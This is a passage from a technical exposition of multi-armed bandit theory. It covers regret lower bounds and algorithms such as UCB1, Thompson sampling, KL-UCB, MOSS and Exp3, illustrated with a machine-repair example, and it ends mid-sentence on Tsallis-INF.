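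With more arms the phase should last longer, because the learner has to spread its early plays more thinly. Another of their bounds reflects this for learners that treat identical best arms alike and play the best arms at least as often when the inferior ones get worse. For example, seven arms might be advertisements with click rates between 4.3% and 5%. The bound for a single arm guarantees a linear phase of 231 rounds for the worst one, whereas the bound for all inferior arms together covers 1,619 rounds, during which at least 43% of the plays go to inferior arms. Garivier and colleagues conclude that many applications never reach the logarithmic phase, especially those with many arms.

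### The worst case

The worst-case bound of √(KT)/20 from *What regret measures* needs no condition on the learner. Garivier and colleagues prove it with the same inequality.

Start from a problem in which all K arms fail with probability ½. The plays add up to T, so some arm k gets at most T/K of them on average. In the rival problem, arm k fails with probability ½ − ε and the other arms stay the same. Each play of arm k carries evidence of kl(½, ½ − ε) = ½ ln(1/(1 − 4ε²)), or about 2ε². Since the learner rarely plays arm k, its record contains little evidence, and its behavior in the rival cannot differ much. Let Z again be arm k's share of the rounds. The lower limit on kl given by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, known as Pinsker's inequality, then yields

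E′[N(k)]/T ≤ 1/K + ½ √((T/K) ln(1/(1 − 4ε²)))

Every round that the learner spends on another arm in the rival costs ε, so its regret there is

R′(T) ≥ εT (1 − 1/K − ½ √((T/K) ln(1/(1 − 4ε²))))

Set ε = ¼√(K/T). The term with the square root is then at most 0.27, and 1/K is at most ½, so the bracket is at least 0.23. Since εT = ¼√(KT), the regret is at least 0.23 × ¼√(KT), which is more than √(KT)/20. Garivier and colleagues add that a different proof improves the constant to 1/8.

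With K = 3 and T = 1,000, the lower bound on R′(T) depends on the gap ε as follows:

| Gap ε in the rival | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.6 |
| 0.005 | 2.9 |
| 0.018 | 6.1 |
| 0.03 | 3.6 |
| 0.04 | none |

The bound is largest when the gap is a constant multiple of √(K/T), which is also the hardest gap in the rough calculation under *How bandits differ from supervised learning*. At smaller gaps the bound is lower because each mistake adds less regret. At a gap of 0.04, the argument fails because the record may contain enough evidence to identify arm k.

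Slivkins obtains the same rate by treating each choice as a guess at the best arm. He places the better arm at random among the K arms. He then proves that while the number of rounds is below a small multiple of K/ε², each guess is wrong with probability at least 1/12, so regret accumulates at a steady rate.

### Several equally good arms

The hard problem above has a single best arm. Many practical problems have several right answers, as when many different programs would all do the same job. Suppose M of the K arms are tied for best. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, show that the best possible worst-case regret is then

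(K − M)/√(KM) × √T

up to logarithmic factors. Earlier work had an upper bound of √(KT/M), which is close to this when M is small but much too high when most arms are good. The table compares the two for 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, without constants and logarithms.

| Best arms M | √(KT/M) | (K − M)/√(KM) × √T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 990 |
| 10 | 316 | 285 |
| 50 | 141 | 71 |
| 90 | 105 | 11 |
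| 99 | 101 | 1 |

An existing algorithm achieves the new rate. It draws a random sample of the arms and runs a standard bandit algorithm on the sample alone. If M is small, the sample must be large enough to contain at least one best arm almost surely. If nearly all arms are best, a small sample probably contains only best arms, and the learner then has no regret. With 99 best arms out of 100, for instance, two randomly drawn arms include the inferior one only 2% of the time. Earlier analyses ignored the runs with zero regret. The improvement applies only to average regret. Ji and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with this rate sometimes has regret of order √T.

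Their lower bound needed a new argument when M is large. If more than half the arms are best, any two such problems share a best arm, and a learner that always played the shared arm would have no regret in either. So they compare many problems with one reference problem in which all arms are equal, where some group of K − M arms gets at least a share (K − M)/K of the plays. Making those arms worse by about 1/√T changes the data too little for the learner to detect within T rounds. It therefore plays them about as often, and its regret is of order ((K − M)/K)√T, up to logarithmic factors.

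To achieve the best rate, the learner must know M to within logarithmic factors. In the example with 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm draws 15 arms if it is told that 50 are best. If only two are best, those 15 arms include neither of them with probability 72%, and the learner then plays inferior arms in every round. If it is told that two are best, it draws 99 arms, which is safe but wasteful if 50 are best. Ji and colleagues prove that every algorithm faces this trade-off. An algorithm that is close to optimal for M best arms must have a regret at least about √(M/B) times the best possible rate on some problem with B best arms, where B is much smaller than M. For M = 50 and B = 2, that is a factor of 5.

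The sampling algorithm can also have less regret than the Lai–Robbins formula gives. The formula includes a term for every inferior arm, but the algorithm never plays most of them. This is possible because the algorithm is not consistent. If its sample size stays fixed as T grows, its regret grows linearly on any problem where the sample may miss every best arm.

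## Algorithms for random losses

Several simple rules come close to the lower bounds, and some match them. All record the average loss of each arm, but they differ in their criteria for retrying an arm with a poor average.

### Explore-then-commit

In the simplest algorithm, *explore-then-commit*, the learner plays each arm m times and then plays the arm with the lowest average loss in every remaining round. A company does this when it shows two versions of a web page to equal numbers of visitors for a week and uses the better-performing one for the rest of the month.

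The trial adds mΔ(a) to the regret for each inferior arm a. After the trial, the learner loses another Δ(a) per round if it has settled on arm a. That can happen only if arm a's average loss in the trial was no higher than the best arm's, and Hoeffding's inequality for two samples limits the probability of this to exp(−mΔ(a)²). Therefore

R(T) ≤ Σₐ Δ(a) [m + (T − Km) exp(−mΔ(a)²)]

A longer trial costs more but makes a wrong choice less likely. With two arms and a gap of Δ, the bound is lowest when m is about

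m = ln(TΔ²)/Δ²

and the regret is then at most about (ln(TΔ²) + 1)/Δ. Suppose the technicians have only treatments 1 and 2, and know that the gap is 0.1 but not which treatment is better. For 1,000 alerts they should try each treatment about 230 times, and their regret is at most about 33. For a million alerts they need about 920 trials of each, and the bound is about 102. Even if the gap has the worst possible size for the horizon, the bound is only about 1.2√T.

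The technicians cannot choose m well for every problem without knowing the gap. If one treatment always works and the other never does, a trial of length m causes m failures. If the gap is about 1/√m, the trial is too short to tell the treatments apart reliably. The technicians then have a substantial chance of settling on the worse one, which would add about 1/√m to the regret per alert, or T/√m in all. The larger of m and T/√m is smallest when the two are equal, at m = T^(2/3). This choice gives a worst-case regret of order T^(2/3), the lowest rate possible for any m. For a million alerts, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

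Slivkins proves a regret bound of order T^(2/3) (K log T)^(1/3) for K arms. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that algorithms with this rate often perform well in practice, and that a learner may not mind linear regret when the gap is too small to notice.

### The price of committing

The learner can also let the data decide when the trial ends. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, worked out how much this helps for two arms whose losses follow normal distributions with variance 1. For large T, the smallest possible regret is a constant times (ln T)/Δ, and the constant depends on what the learner knows and may do:

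| | Trial of fixed length | Trial that ends when the data are clear | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gap unknown | no suitable length | 4 | 2 |

A trial that can end early needs far fewer plays, because the early losses are often lopsided enough to identify the better action. But committing to that action afterwards still doubles the regret compared with never committing, whether or not the learner knows the gap.

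The doubling comes from how accurately the learner knows each arm's mean loss. At the end of a trial, both arms have had n plays and both averages are uncertain, so the arms could be equal if the two averages were off by Δ/2 in opposite directions. For normal losses with variance 1, n plays of an arm give evidence of nx²/2 against an error of size x, so the two arms together give nΔ²/4. A learner that never commits plays the better arm most of the time and soon knows its mean loss accurately. The arms could then be equal only if the inferior arm's average were off by the whole gap Δ, and n plays of that arm give evidence of nΔ²/2 against this. This learner therefore needs half as many plays of the inferior arm to reach the same certainty.

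Garivier and colleagues simulated five strategies with a gap Δ of 0.2, using 400,000 runs to estimate each regret. For long horizons, the strategies ranked as the theory predicts. For short horizons, the explore-then-commit rule that was not given the gap did very well. It fell behind only when TΔ² was much larger than 10, which for this gap means a horizon T much longer than 250 rounds.

Committing to one arm after a trial also increases regret by a smaller factor when there are more arms. If all the inferior arms are equally bad, the long-run regret of a well-designed trial is at most 1 + 1/√(K − 1) times the smallest possible. This factor is 2 for two arms and 1.33 for ten.

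### Spreading out the exploration

Explore-then-commit explores only at the start, whereas the *ε-greedy* rule explores throughout. In each round, ε-greedy plays a random arm with probability ε and otherwise plays the arm with the lowest average loss. As long as ε stays at 0.1, the technicians choose at random for about one alert in ten, which causes about 13 extra failures per 1,000 alerts. They have to reduce ε over time to bring that rate to zero.

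Reducing ε in proportion to t^(−1/3) again gives regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms. Slivkins notes that this bound holds after every round, so the learner does not need to know the horizon. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that regret grows only logarithmically if ε is the smaller of 1 and cK/(d²t), where d is no larger than the smallest gap and c is a constant above 5. For the three treatments, d = 0.1 and c = 5 make ε equal to 1 for the first 1,500 alerts, so the data don't affect the rule's choices until then.

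The rule's random picks also don't depend on past results. It picks treatment 3 at random as often as treatment 2, even after hundreds of trials have shown that treatment 3 is much worse.

### UCB1

Auer and colleagues also introduced UCB1, which needs neither the gaps nor the horizon. It plays each arm once. After that, it plays the arm with the smallest value of

average loss of a − √(2 ln t / N(a))

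where t is the number of rounds so far and N(a) is the number of times the learner has played arm a. The square root is a margin for uncertainty. It shrinks as the arm gets more plays and grows slowly while the learner neglects the arm. The result is an optimistic estimate, a low value that the arm's true mean loss is unlikely to lie below. (UCB stands for *upper confidence bound*, as in LinUCB.)

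Suppose treatment A has failed 2 times in 10 and treatment B has failed on its only try. The greedy rule never uses B again, even though one failure is little evidence about a treatment. UCB1 computes 0.2 − √(2 ln 11/10) = −0.49 for A and 1 − √(2 ln 11) = −1.19 for B, so it tries B next.

*Optimism in the face of uncertainty* means acting on the most favorable estimate that the data allow. The learner plays a good arm if the estimate is right, and otherwise collects data on the chosen arm that make its estimate less favorable.

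Lai and Robbins had used optimistic estimates in 1985, but computing theirs generally required the entire sequence of an arm's results, and their guarantee held only as T goes to infinity. UCB1 needs only each arm's average and number of plays, and its guarantee holds at every horizon:

R(T) ≤ 8 Σₐ (ln T)/Δ(a) + (1 + π²/3) Σₐ Δ(a)

Both sums run over the inferior arms.

The proof limits the number of times UCB1 plays an inferior arm a. UCB1 prefers arm a to the best arm in round t only if at least one of these statements is true:

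- **Bad luck for the best arm.** Its average loss exceeds μ⋆ by at least its margin.
- **Good luck for arm a.** Its average loss is below μ(a) by more than its margin.
- **Too few plays of arm a.** Its margin is more than half the gap, so that 2√(2 ln t/N(a)) > Δ(a).

If all three are false, the optimistic estimate for arm a is at least μ(a) − Δ(a) = μ⋆ and the estimate for the best arm is below μ⋆, so UCB1 would not play arm a.

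Arm a has enough plays once N(a) reaches 8(ln T)/Δ(a)². After that, UCB1 can play it only because of luck. For an arm with a fixed number s of plays, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error as large as the margin to

exp(−2s × 2(ln t)/s) = t⁻⁴

Because the number of plays depends on the losses, the proof adds up the probabilities for every possible pair of counts for the two arms. There are at most t² pairs, each with a probability of at most 2t⁻⁴, so luck misleads UCB1 in round t with probability at most 2/t². Over all rounds these probabilities add up to at most π²/3, and so

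E[N(a)] ≤ 8(ln T)/Δ(a)² + 1 + π²/3

Multiplying by the gaps and adding up the arms gives the bound on regret.

### What the bound means for the repairs

For the three treatments, the bound is about 740 extra failures at 1,000 alerts. This is useless, because always using treatment 3 would cause only 300. At a million alerts, the bound is about 1,475, compared with about 133,000 extra failures for random choice. The bound drops below the extra failures from random choice after about 7,100 alerts.

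UCB1's regret is much lower than its bound. If we ignore chance, it divides its plays so that the optimistic estimates of all three treatments stay equal. At 1,000 alerts, that means about 692, 237 and 71 plays, for a regret of about 45. The same calculation gives a regret of about 340 at a million alerts.

The proof is loose because it requires arm a's margin to shrink to half the gap, to leave room for errors in arm a's own average. In a long run that average is close to μ(a), so UCB1 stops playing the arm when the margin is about equal to the gap, which takes a quarter as many plays. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a family of rules with the margin √(α ln t/(2N(a))), in which UCB1 has α = 4. A refined analysis shows that the long-run regret is about α(ln T)/(2Δ(a)) per inferior arm for any α above 1. (The bound with a constant of 6 in *What regret measures* corresponds to α = 3.) A smaller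 α reduces exploration and average regret but makes very large regret more likely (see *When low average regret is not enough*).

The proof only requires that the expected loss of an arm's next play is always μ(a), whatever its earlier losses were. This is weaker than the full stochastic model, because the losses of different arms may depend on each other and the losses of one arm need not be independent. For example, the proof still holds if a shared cause makes all treatments fail on the same machines, but not if a run of machines comes from one defective batch, because earlier failures then predict the next one.

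### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling* draws a value for each arm's mean loss from a probability distribution that represents the learner's beliefs, then plays the arm with the smallest draw. Thompson simulated this rule with ball bearings in 1935.

For losses of 0 or 1, the learner's belief is usually a *Beta distribution*, because updating it only requires counting failures and successes. If the learner starts by giving equal weight to every failure probability from 0 to 1, its belief after f failures and s successes is Beta(f + 1, s + 1), whose mean is (f + 1)/(f + s + 2).

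In the example with treatments A and B, the belief about A is Beta(3, 9) and the belief about B is Beta(2, 1). The probability that B's draw is below a given value x is x². The probability that B's draw is below A's is therefore the average of x² over A's distribution:

(3 × 4)/(12 × 13) = 1/13

Thompson sampling retries B with probability 1/13, while the greedy rule stops choosing B and UCB1 quickly returns to it.

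The probability of a retry also shows why the rule explores about as much as it should. Suppose A fails on 20% of machines, and the technicians have tried it often enough to know this. If B has failed all n times they tried it, its next draw is below 0.2 with probability 0.2^(n+1), so each further failure makes another try five times less likely. Over T alerts, the technicians keep trying B until T × 0.2ⁿ is about 1, or n = (ln T)/(ln 5). Since kl(1, 0.2) = ln 5, this is the number of plays in the Lai–Robbins theorem for a treatment that always fails. For a million alerts, n is between 8 and 9.

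This is a heuristic for one special case, but the theorem holds for any failure probabilities. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi date the first proof that Thompson sampling has logarithmic regret to 2012, almost eighty years after Thompson's first paper. In the same year, researchers proved that its regret reaches the Lai–Robbins constant when losses are 0 or 1. The rule comes from Bayesian reasoning, but these results hold for every fixed set of failure probabilities, not just on average over a prior.

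A learner can also use the prior to include what it already knows, for instance from the manufacturer's tests. This is the main reason for the renewed interest in the rule, but a confident, wrong prior does damage. Suppose the technicians start with a belief about treatment 1 as strong as if they had seen it fail in 50 of 100 trials. Once they know that treatment 2 fails on 30% of machines, a draw for treatment 1 falls below 0.3 less than once in 50,000 alerts, unless early trials have already weakened the belief.

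### How KL-UCB reaches the Lai–Robbins constant

The margin in UCB1 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any losses between 0 and 1 and treats every failure probability as if it were near one half. Averages near 0 or 1 are more accurate than this margin implies. In 100 trials, a treatment that fails on 1% of machines will rarely show a failure rate of 10%, but a rate of 60% would not be surprising for one that fails half the time.

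*KL-UCB* takes this into account by measuring evidence with the KL divergence. Its optimistic estimate for arm a is the smallest q such that

N(a) × kl(average loss of a, q) ≤ ln t

So q is the lowest failure probability that is still plausible given the results so far. (Some versions add a more slowly growing term to ln t.) After 11 rounds, q is 1/11, or about 0.09, for treatment B, which has failed in its only try. For treatment A it is about 0.03, so KL-UCB stays with A for now. If A keeps failing one time in five, the rule returns to B after a little more than 20 trials of A.

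After a long run, the learner knows μ⋆ almost exactly, and KL-UCB stops playing an inferior arm once μ⋆ is no longer a plausible mean for that arm. This happens when N(a) kl(μ(a), μ⋆) reaches ln T, so the arm gets about (ln T)/kl(μ(a), μ⋆) plays, which matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound. Rules based on Hoeffding's inequality replace the KL divergence with 2Δ(a)², which is never larger, so they play the arm at least as often. The table shows the long-run number of plays per unit of ln T.

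| Rule | Plays of treatment 2 | Plays of treatment 3 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 200 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| Hoeffding margin with α close to 1 | 50 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| KL-UCB | 35.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

Most of UCB1's excess regret comes from its wide margin. Once the margin is as narrow as the theory allows, using the KL divergence cuts the remaining regret by about a quarter. The reduction is much larger when failures are rare. If the best treatment fails on 1% of machines and another fails on 2%, KL-UCB needs about 255 plays of the worse one per unit of ln T to rule it out, while UCB with the narrow Hoeffding margin needs 5,000.

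KL-UCB also works for losses anywhere between 0 and 1, such as downtime as a fraction of the longest possible downtime. Its confidence intervals remain valid because, of all distributions on that range with a given mean, the one that takes only the values 0 and 1 is the most spread out. For less spread-out losses, the intervals are wider than necessary, and a rule that uses the full distribution of the losses can do better.

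### MOSS and the extra logarithm

UCB1 and KL-UCB have a worst-case regret of order √(KT ln T), which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(ln T). *MOSS*, short for "minimax optimal strategy in the stochastic case", removes this factor with a different margin:

√( ln(T/(K N(a))) / N(a) )

The MOSS margin is zero once N(a) exceeds T/K. With 1,000 alerts and three treatments, a treatment tried 100 times gets a margin of 0.11 under MOSS and 0.37 under UCB1.

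The change works because the hardest gap is about √(K/T). At that gap, it takes about 1/Δ² = T/K plays to tell an arm from the best one, and by then T/(K N(a)) is about 1 and its logarithm is close to zero. UCB1 still demands evidence of order ln T there, although a mistake at such a small gap does not cost enough to justify it. For larger gaps, a mistake costs more and the learner detects it after fewer plays, so T/(K N(a)) is larger and MOSS demands more evidence. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi quote a regret bound for MOSS that is, up to a constant factor, the smaller of √(KT) and

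(K/Δ) ln(TΔ²/K)

where Δ is the smallest gap.

MOSS can do much worse than UCB1 when the gaps are very unequal. Suppose there are K arms and T = K³ rounds, and the losses are normally distributed with variance 1. One arm has a gap of 1/K, and all the other inferior arms have a gap of 1. MOSS's margin for an arm falls to zero after T/K = K² plays. By then the learner cannot yet tell the two good arms apart, because the evidence, measured as the number of plays times the squared gap, is only about 1. It may well settle on the worse of the two, which adds regret of 1/K per round over K³ rounds, or K² in all. UCB1 keeps comparing the two arms until the evidence reaches about ln T, and its regret is of order K ln K. With 100 arms, ignoring constants, the regret is about 460 for UCB1 and 10,000 for MOSS.

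MOSS mistakenly treats the rounds as divided equally among all K arms, but in this problem the learner can discard all but two of them almost immediately.

### Rules that are optimal in both senses

Lattimore (2018) observes that worst-case regret hides structure that matters in practice, because a good strategy should also have less regret on easier problems. He calls a strategy *asymptotically optimal* if its regret divided by ln T approaches the smallest possible value on every problem. KL-UCB has this property for losses of 0 or 1, but its worst-case regret has the extra logarithm. MOSS has the best worst-case rate, but its constant in front of ln T is too large for asymptotic optimality.

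In their work on explore-then-commit, Garivier and colleagues found a rule, UCB*, that has both properties for two arms with normal losses. It uses the margin √(2 ln(T/N(a))/N(a)). Like MOSS, it divides the horizon by the number of plays inside the logarithm, but it does not also divide by K. Its regret grows like 2(ln T)/Δ in the long run and never exceeds 33√T + Δ. With more arms it is still asymptotically optimal, but its worst-case regret is a factor of √(log K) above the best possible.

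In 2012 Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi posed the open problem of finding a strategy that always does at least as well as both MOSS and another rule whose regret bound depends on every arm's gap. Later algorithms have come close. One from 2017 combines the divergence of KL-UCB with the margin of MOSS. For losses of 0 or 1, it is asymptotically optimal and has the best worst-case rate up to a constant. AdaUCB, which sets each arm's margin according to how many other arms are still in contention, has the same two properties for normal losses, and its regret is never more than a constant times that of UCB.

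### What the user must know

The methods differ in what the technicians have to supply before they start.

| Method | Horizon | Other knowledge | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit, fixed m | needed | gaps, to choose m well | T^(2/3) if the gaps are unknown |
| ε-greedy with ε of order 1/t | not needed | lower limit on the gaps | no guarantee if the limit is wrong |
| UCB1 | not needed | range of the losses | √(KT ln T) |
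| KL-UCB | not needed | range of the losses | √(KT ln T) |
| MOSS | needed | range of the losses | √(KT) |
| Thompson sampling | not needed | a prior | √(KT), up to logarithms |

**Horizon.** A learner that does not know T can run MOSS for 1 round, then restart it for 2 rounds, then 4, and so on. This *doubling trick* keeps the worst-case regret of order √(KT), with a constant at most about 3.4 times as large. But each restart discards all earlier data, and a logarithmic regret bound grows to order (log T)², because each of the roughly log₂ T restarts adds its own logarithmic term.

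**Range of the losses.** If the technicians measure losses in hours of downtime and forget to divide by the longest possible downtime, the margins in UCB1 are too small for the spread of the data, and UCB1 behaves more like the greedy rule. If downtime has no upper limit, they can use a more robust average. One such method splits an arm's losses into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, so a single enormous loss distorts only one group's average. For losses whose second moment is at most 1, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that a rule of this kind has a regret of at most Σₐ (32(ln T)/Δ(a) + 5Δ(a)), which still grows only logarithmically in T.

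**Gaps.** Knowing both the gap and the best mean loss helps more than knowing the gap alone. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) describes a rule for two arms that uses both and has a regret of at most Δ + 16/Δ at any horizon, where Δ is the gap. For a gap of 0.1, this bound is about 160, whether there are a thousand alerts or a billion.

To test how much such knowledge matters in practice, Auer and colleagues compared three rules on seven problems with losses of 0 or 1, three with two arms and four with ten. They averaged 100 runs of 100,000 rounds each. An ε-greedy rule that was given the size of the gap, with c chosen separately for each problem, almost always performed best. But its performance worsened quickly when c was wrong, and no single value of c worked for all seven problems. It also did poorly on two of the ten-arm problems because it explored all the bad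 arms equally often.

*UCB1-tuned* did about as well as the well-tuned ε-greedy rule without needing such tuning, and substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all the experiments. Its margin is √(V ln t/N(a)), where V is the variance of the arm's losses so far plus a correction for uncertainty, capped at 1/4. UCB1's margin is therefore at least 2.8 times as wide. Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for UCB1-tuned. UCB1 also had far more regret than IMED in Balsubramani's tests with movie ratings.

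### Delayed and batched feedback

All these rules assume that the learner sees the result of one choice before it makes the next. Suppose instead that 50 alerts arrive every day and the technicians learn the outcomes only the next morning. UCB1 is deterministic, so it makes the same choice all day if the record doesn't change. If treatment A has failed 2 times in 10 and treatment B has failed on its only try, UCB1 chooses B for all 50 machines. If B is as bad as treatment 3, which fails half the time, and A is as good as treatment 1, this causes an average of 15 more failures that day than choosing A for all of them.

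Thompson sampling draws new values for each machine, so even with a frozen record it spreads its choices. On average it sends about 4 of the 50 machines to B, which is enough to learn whether the first failure was bad luck. On the very first day, with no record at all, it divides the machines roughly equally among the treatments. Its advantage here comes from the randomization itself, which the learner gets for free. (Exp3, the main algorithm for arbitrary losses, also randomizes, but to keep an opponent from predicting its choices; see *Losses that follow no fixed distribution*.)

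A deterministic rule can avoid the repetition if it also counts machines whose results haven't arrived. The technicians add each assigned machine to N(a) immediately and leave the average loss unchanged until the result arrives. In the example, B's margin shrinks with every machine sent to B, and after two machines, A has the lower estimate. Over the day, about 5 of the 50 machines go to B, close to the number under Thompson sampling.

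Batches do little harm if they grow in proportion to the amount of data. Auer and colleagues designed UCB2, a variant that plays each chosen arm for a whole epoch. An arm's r-th epoch ends when the arm has been played about (1 + α)^r times in total, where α is a small constant that the learner chooses. With α = 0.1, each arm has at most about 145 epochs in a million rounds, so with three treatments the technicians make at most about 435 decisions instead of a million. The main term of UCB2's regret bound is (1 + α)(1 + 4α)(ln T)/(2Δ(a)) per inferior arm. For α = 0.1, this is about a tenth of the main term in UCB1's bound. As α shrinks, the main term approaches (ln T)/(2Δ(a)), but another term that does not depend on T grows without limit. In the simulations, UCB2 was always slightly worse than UCB1-tuned.

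Explore-then-commit needs feedback only once, at the end of the trial, which suits a clinic that receives all its results together. A later version, double explore-then-commit, explores again after its first choice before committing. It still changes its choice only a few times, but for two arms with normal losses it lowers the constant in front of (ln T)/Δ in the long-run regret from 4 to 2, the best that any rule can achieve without knowing the gap.

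## Losses that follow no fixed distribution

The algorithms in the previous section use an arm's past average to predict its future losses, which makes sense only if the arm's distribution stays fixed. In the adversarial bandit, the losses may be any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi picture a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every slot machine in every round. A gambler can still aim for low regret, because regret compares the gambler's winnings with those from always playing the best single machine, which are also low if every machine pays badly.

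Until the part on opponents that react, we assume that the whole table of losses is complete before play begins.

### Why the learner must randomize

Suppose three models of machine arrive in strict rotation, and each of three treatments fails only on the model with the same number. The technicians do not notice the models and choose treatments with UCB1, a deterministic rule. It starts by trying treatments 1, 2 and 3 in order, and all three fail. Their averages and margins are now equal, so if UCB1 breaks ties in favor of the lower-numbered treatment, it returns to treatment 1 when model 1 arrives again. The pattern repeats forever. After 1,000 alerts, UCB1 has failed 1,000 times, while any single treatment would have failed about 333 times.

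An opponent can build such a table for any deterministic rule. The rule's next choice follows from the losses so far, so the opponent can simulate the game in advance and give a loss of 1 to whichever arm the rule is about to play and 0 to the others. The learner's total loss is then T. The table has K rows and only T losses of 1, so some row has at most T/K of them, and the regret is at least T(1 − 1/K). *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a version of this proof for full information, so deterministic rules have this problem even when the learner sees every loss.

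The opponent may know the learner's rule but not its random draws. On the rotating machines, a uniformly random choice fails a third of the time, as does the best treatment. But if one treatment always works and the other two never do, a uniformly random choice fails two thirds of the time, so the learner has to adjust its probabilities in response to the losses.

Under full information, an algorithm called *Hedge* does this. It plays arm a with probability proportional to exp(−η L(a)), where L(a) is the arm's total loss so far and η is a small positive number, the *learning rate*. With η = 0.1, a treatment that has failed 10 more times than another is chosen with e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 times the other's probability. A high learning rate makes Hedge behave almost like follow the leader, which an opponent can exploit, and a low one makes it slow to drop a bad arm.

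### Importance weighting

A bandit learner cannot run Hedge directly, because it doesn't know the arms' total losses. If it added up only the losses it saw, an arm could look good merely because the learner rarely played it. *Importance weighting* corrects for this. After each round, the learner divides the observed loss by the probability with which it chose that arm, and it records 0 for every other arm:

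ℓ̃(t, a) = ℓ(t, a)/pₜ(a) if the learner played arm a, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the learner plays an arm with probability 0.1 and the arm's loss in that round is 0.5. The learner records 0.5/0.1 = 5 if it plays the arm and 0 otherwise, so the average recorded value is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, the true loss. The calculation works for any loss and any positive probability, however the losses arose.

The disadvantage is that the estimate is noisy. In the example, its variance is 0.1 × 5² − 0.5² = 2.25, although the loss was fixed. In general the variance is ℓ²(1/p − 1), so with the same loss and a probability of 0.01 it would be about 25.

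Hartline calls the method *propensity scoring*, a term from causal inference. It could have worked even on the foreman's misleading repair log, if the foreman had assigned treatments at random with known probabilities that favored treatment 1 on worn machines.

### Exp3

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire put the two ideas together in an algorithm they published in 2002. *Exp3*, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", is Hedge with estimated losses. In the version for losses, it keeps an estimated total L̃(a) for each arm, starting at 0, and repeats three steps:

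1. Give each arm the probability pₜ(a) = exp(−η L̃(a)) / Σ_b exp(−η L̃(b)).
2. Draw an arm from these probabilities, play it and observe its loss.
3. Divide the loss by the arm's probability and add the result to that arm's estimated total. The other totals stay the same.

For three treatments and 1,000 alerts, the best learning rate according to the proof below is 0.027. On the first machine, each treatment has probability 1/3. If the technicians draw treatment 1 and it fails, its estimated total loss becomes 3 and its probability drops to 31.6%, while the other two rise to 34.2%. If it works, the probabilities don't change, because the loss estimate is 0 for all three treatments. Exp3 needs no separate rule for exploration, because a neglected arm's estimated total stays the same while the others grow, so its probability recovers.

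The proof, which Seldin gives in full, follows the total weight W = Σₐ exp(−η L̃(a)). The weight is K at the start, and round t multiplies it by

Σₐ pₜ(a) exp(−η ℓ̃(t, a))

For x ≥ 0, e⁻ˣ is at most 1 − x + x²/2, and 1 + y is never more than eʸ. The factor is therefore at most exp(−η mₜ + η² vₜ/2), where mₜ = Σₐ pₜ(a) ℓ̃(t, a) and vₜ = Σₐ pₜ(a) ℓ̃(t, a)². The final weight is also at least as large as the weight of any single arm a, which is exp(−η L̃(a)). Combining these facts and taking logarithms gives

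Σₜ mₜ − L̃(a) ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) Σₜ vₜ

Only the arm that the learner played contributes to mₜ and vₜ. In mₜ its probability cancels, so mₜ is exactly the loss that the learner incurred. On average, L̃(a) is the arm's true total, so the left side is on average the regret against arm a. In vₜ one factor of the probability remains, so vₜ is at most 1/pₜ(A(t)). This number can be huge, but the learner draws arm a only with probability pₜ(a), so its average is

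Σₐ pₜ(a) × 1/pₜ(a) = K

Seldin calls this step "the bandit magic". The result is

R(T) ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2

and the best choice, η = √(2 ln K/(KT)), makes the bound √(2KT ln K). For K = 3 and T = 1,000 it is about 81. On the rotating machines, Exp3 therefore fails at most about 414 times on average, compared with 1,000 for UCB1. If the technicians don't know the horizon, they can let η shrink over time, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that the bound then rises to 2√(KT ln K), or about 115.

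Under full information, vₜ is at most 1, while under bandit feedback it is at most K on average, which explains the factor of √K between the two regret bounds. The lower bound of order √(KT) from *The least regret any algorithm can achieve* also applies here, since an opponent may draw the losses at random. Exp3's regret bound is within a factor of √(ln K) of this lower bound.

### Turning a bandit problem into a full-information one

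Importance weighting is not specific to Hedge. Hartline describes a wrapper that turns any full-information algorithm into a bandit algorithm. In each round, the wrapper takes the inner algorithm's recommended probabilities and mixes in a small share ε of uniformly random choice. It then draws an arm and gives the inner algorithm an estimated loss for every arm, as if the wrapper had observed all the losses.

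The inner algorithm must have a guarantee for arbitrary losses, even when the real losses are random, because the loss estimates it receives depend on the wrapper's earlier choices and so are not independent draws from fixed distributions. Follow the leader works well on random losses under full information, but it lacks such a guarantee.

This generality weakens the bound. Hartline's proof uses only the largest value an estimate can take, K/ε, and bounds the total regret by 3T^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3), about 446 for the repairs. The direct proof for Exp3 gives a much tighter bound because it takes into account that very large estimates are very rare.

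### One algorithm for random and arbitrary losses

UCB1 has logarithmic regret on random losses but fails on all the rotating machines. Exp3's regret bound holds for every table of losses, but it grows with √T even when the losses are random and easy to learn from. Technicians who don't know whether the losses are random would like both guarantees. *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret…* (Zhang, 2026) traces research on this goal to a 2012 algorithm by Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins.

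Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin reached it in 2021 with *Tsallis-INF*, a refinement of an algorithm by Jean-Yves Audibert and Bubeck. It belongs to a family called *follow the regularized leader*, whose members choose the probabilities p that minimize

Σₐ p(a) L̃(a) + Ψ(p)/η

The first term alone would put all the probability on the arm with the lowest estimated total. The second, the *regularizer*, penalizes concentrated probabilities. With Ψ(p) = Σₐ p(a) ln p(a), the solution is Exp3. Tsallis-INF uses Ψ(p) = −2 Σₐ √p(a) instead, and setting the derivative to zero gives

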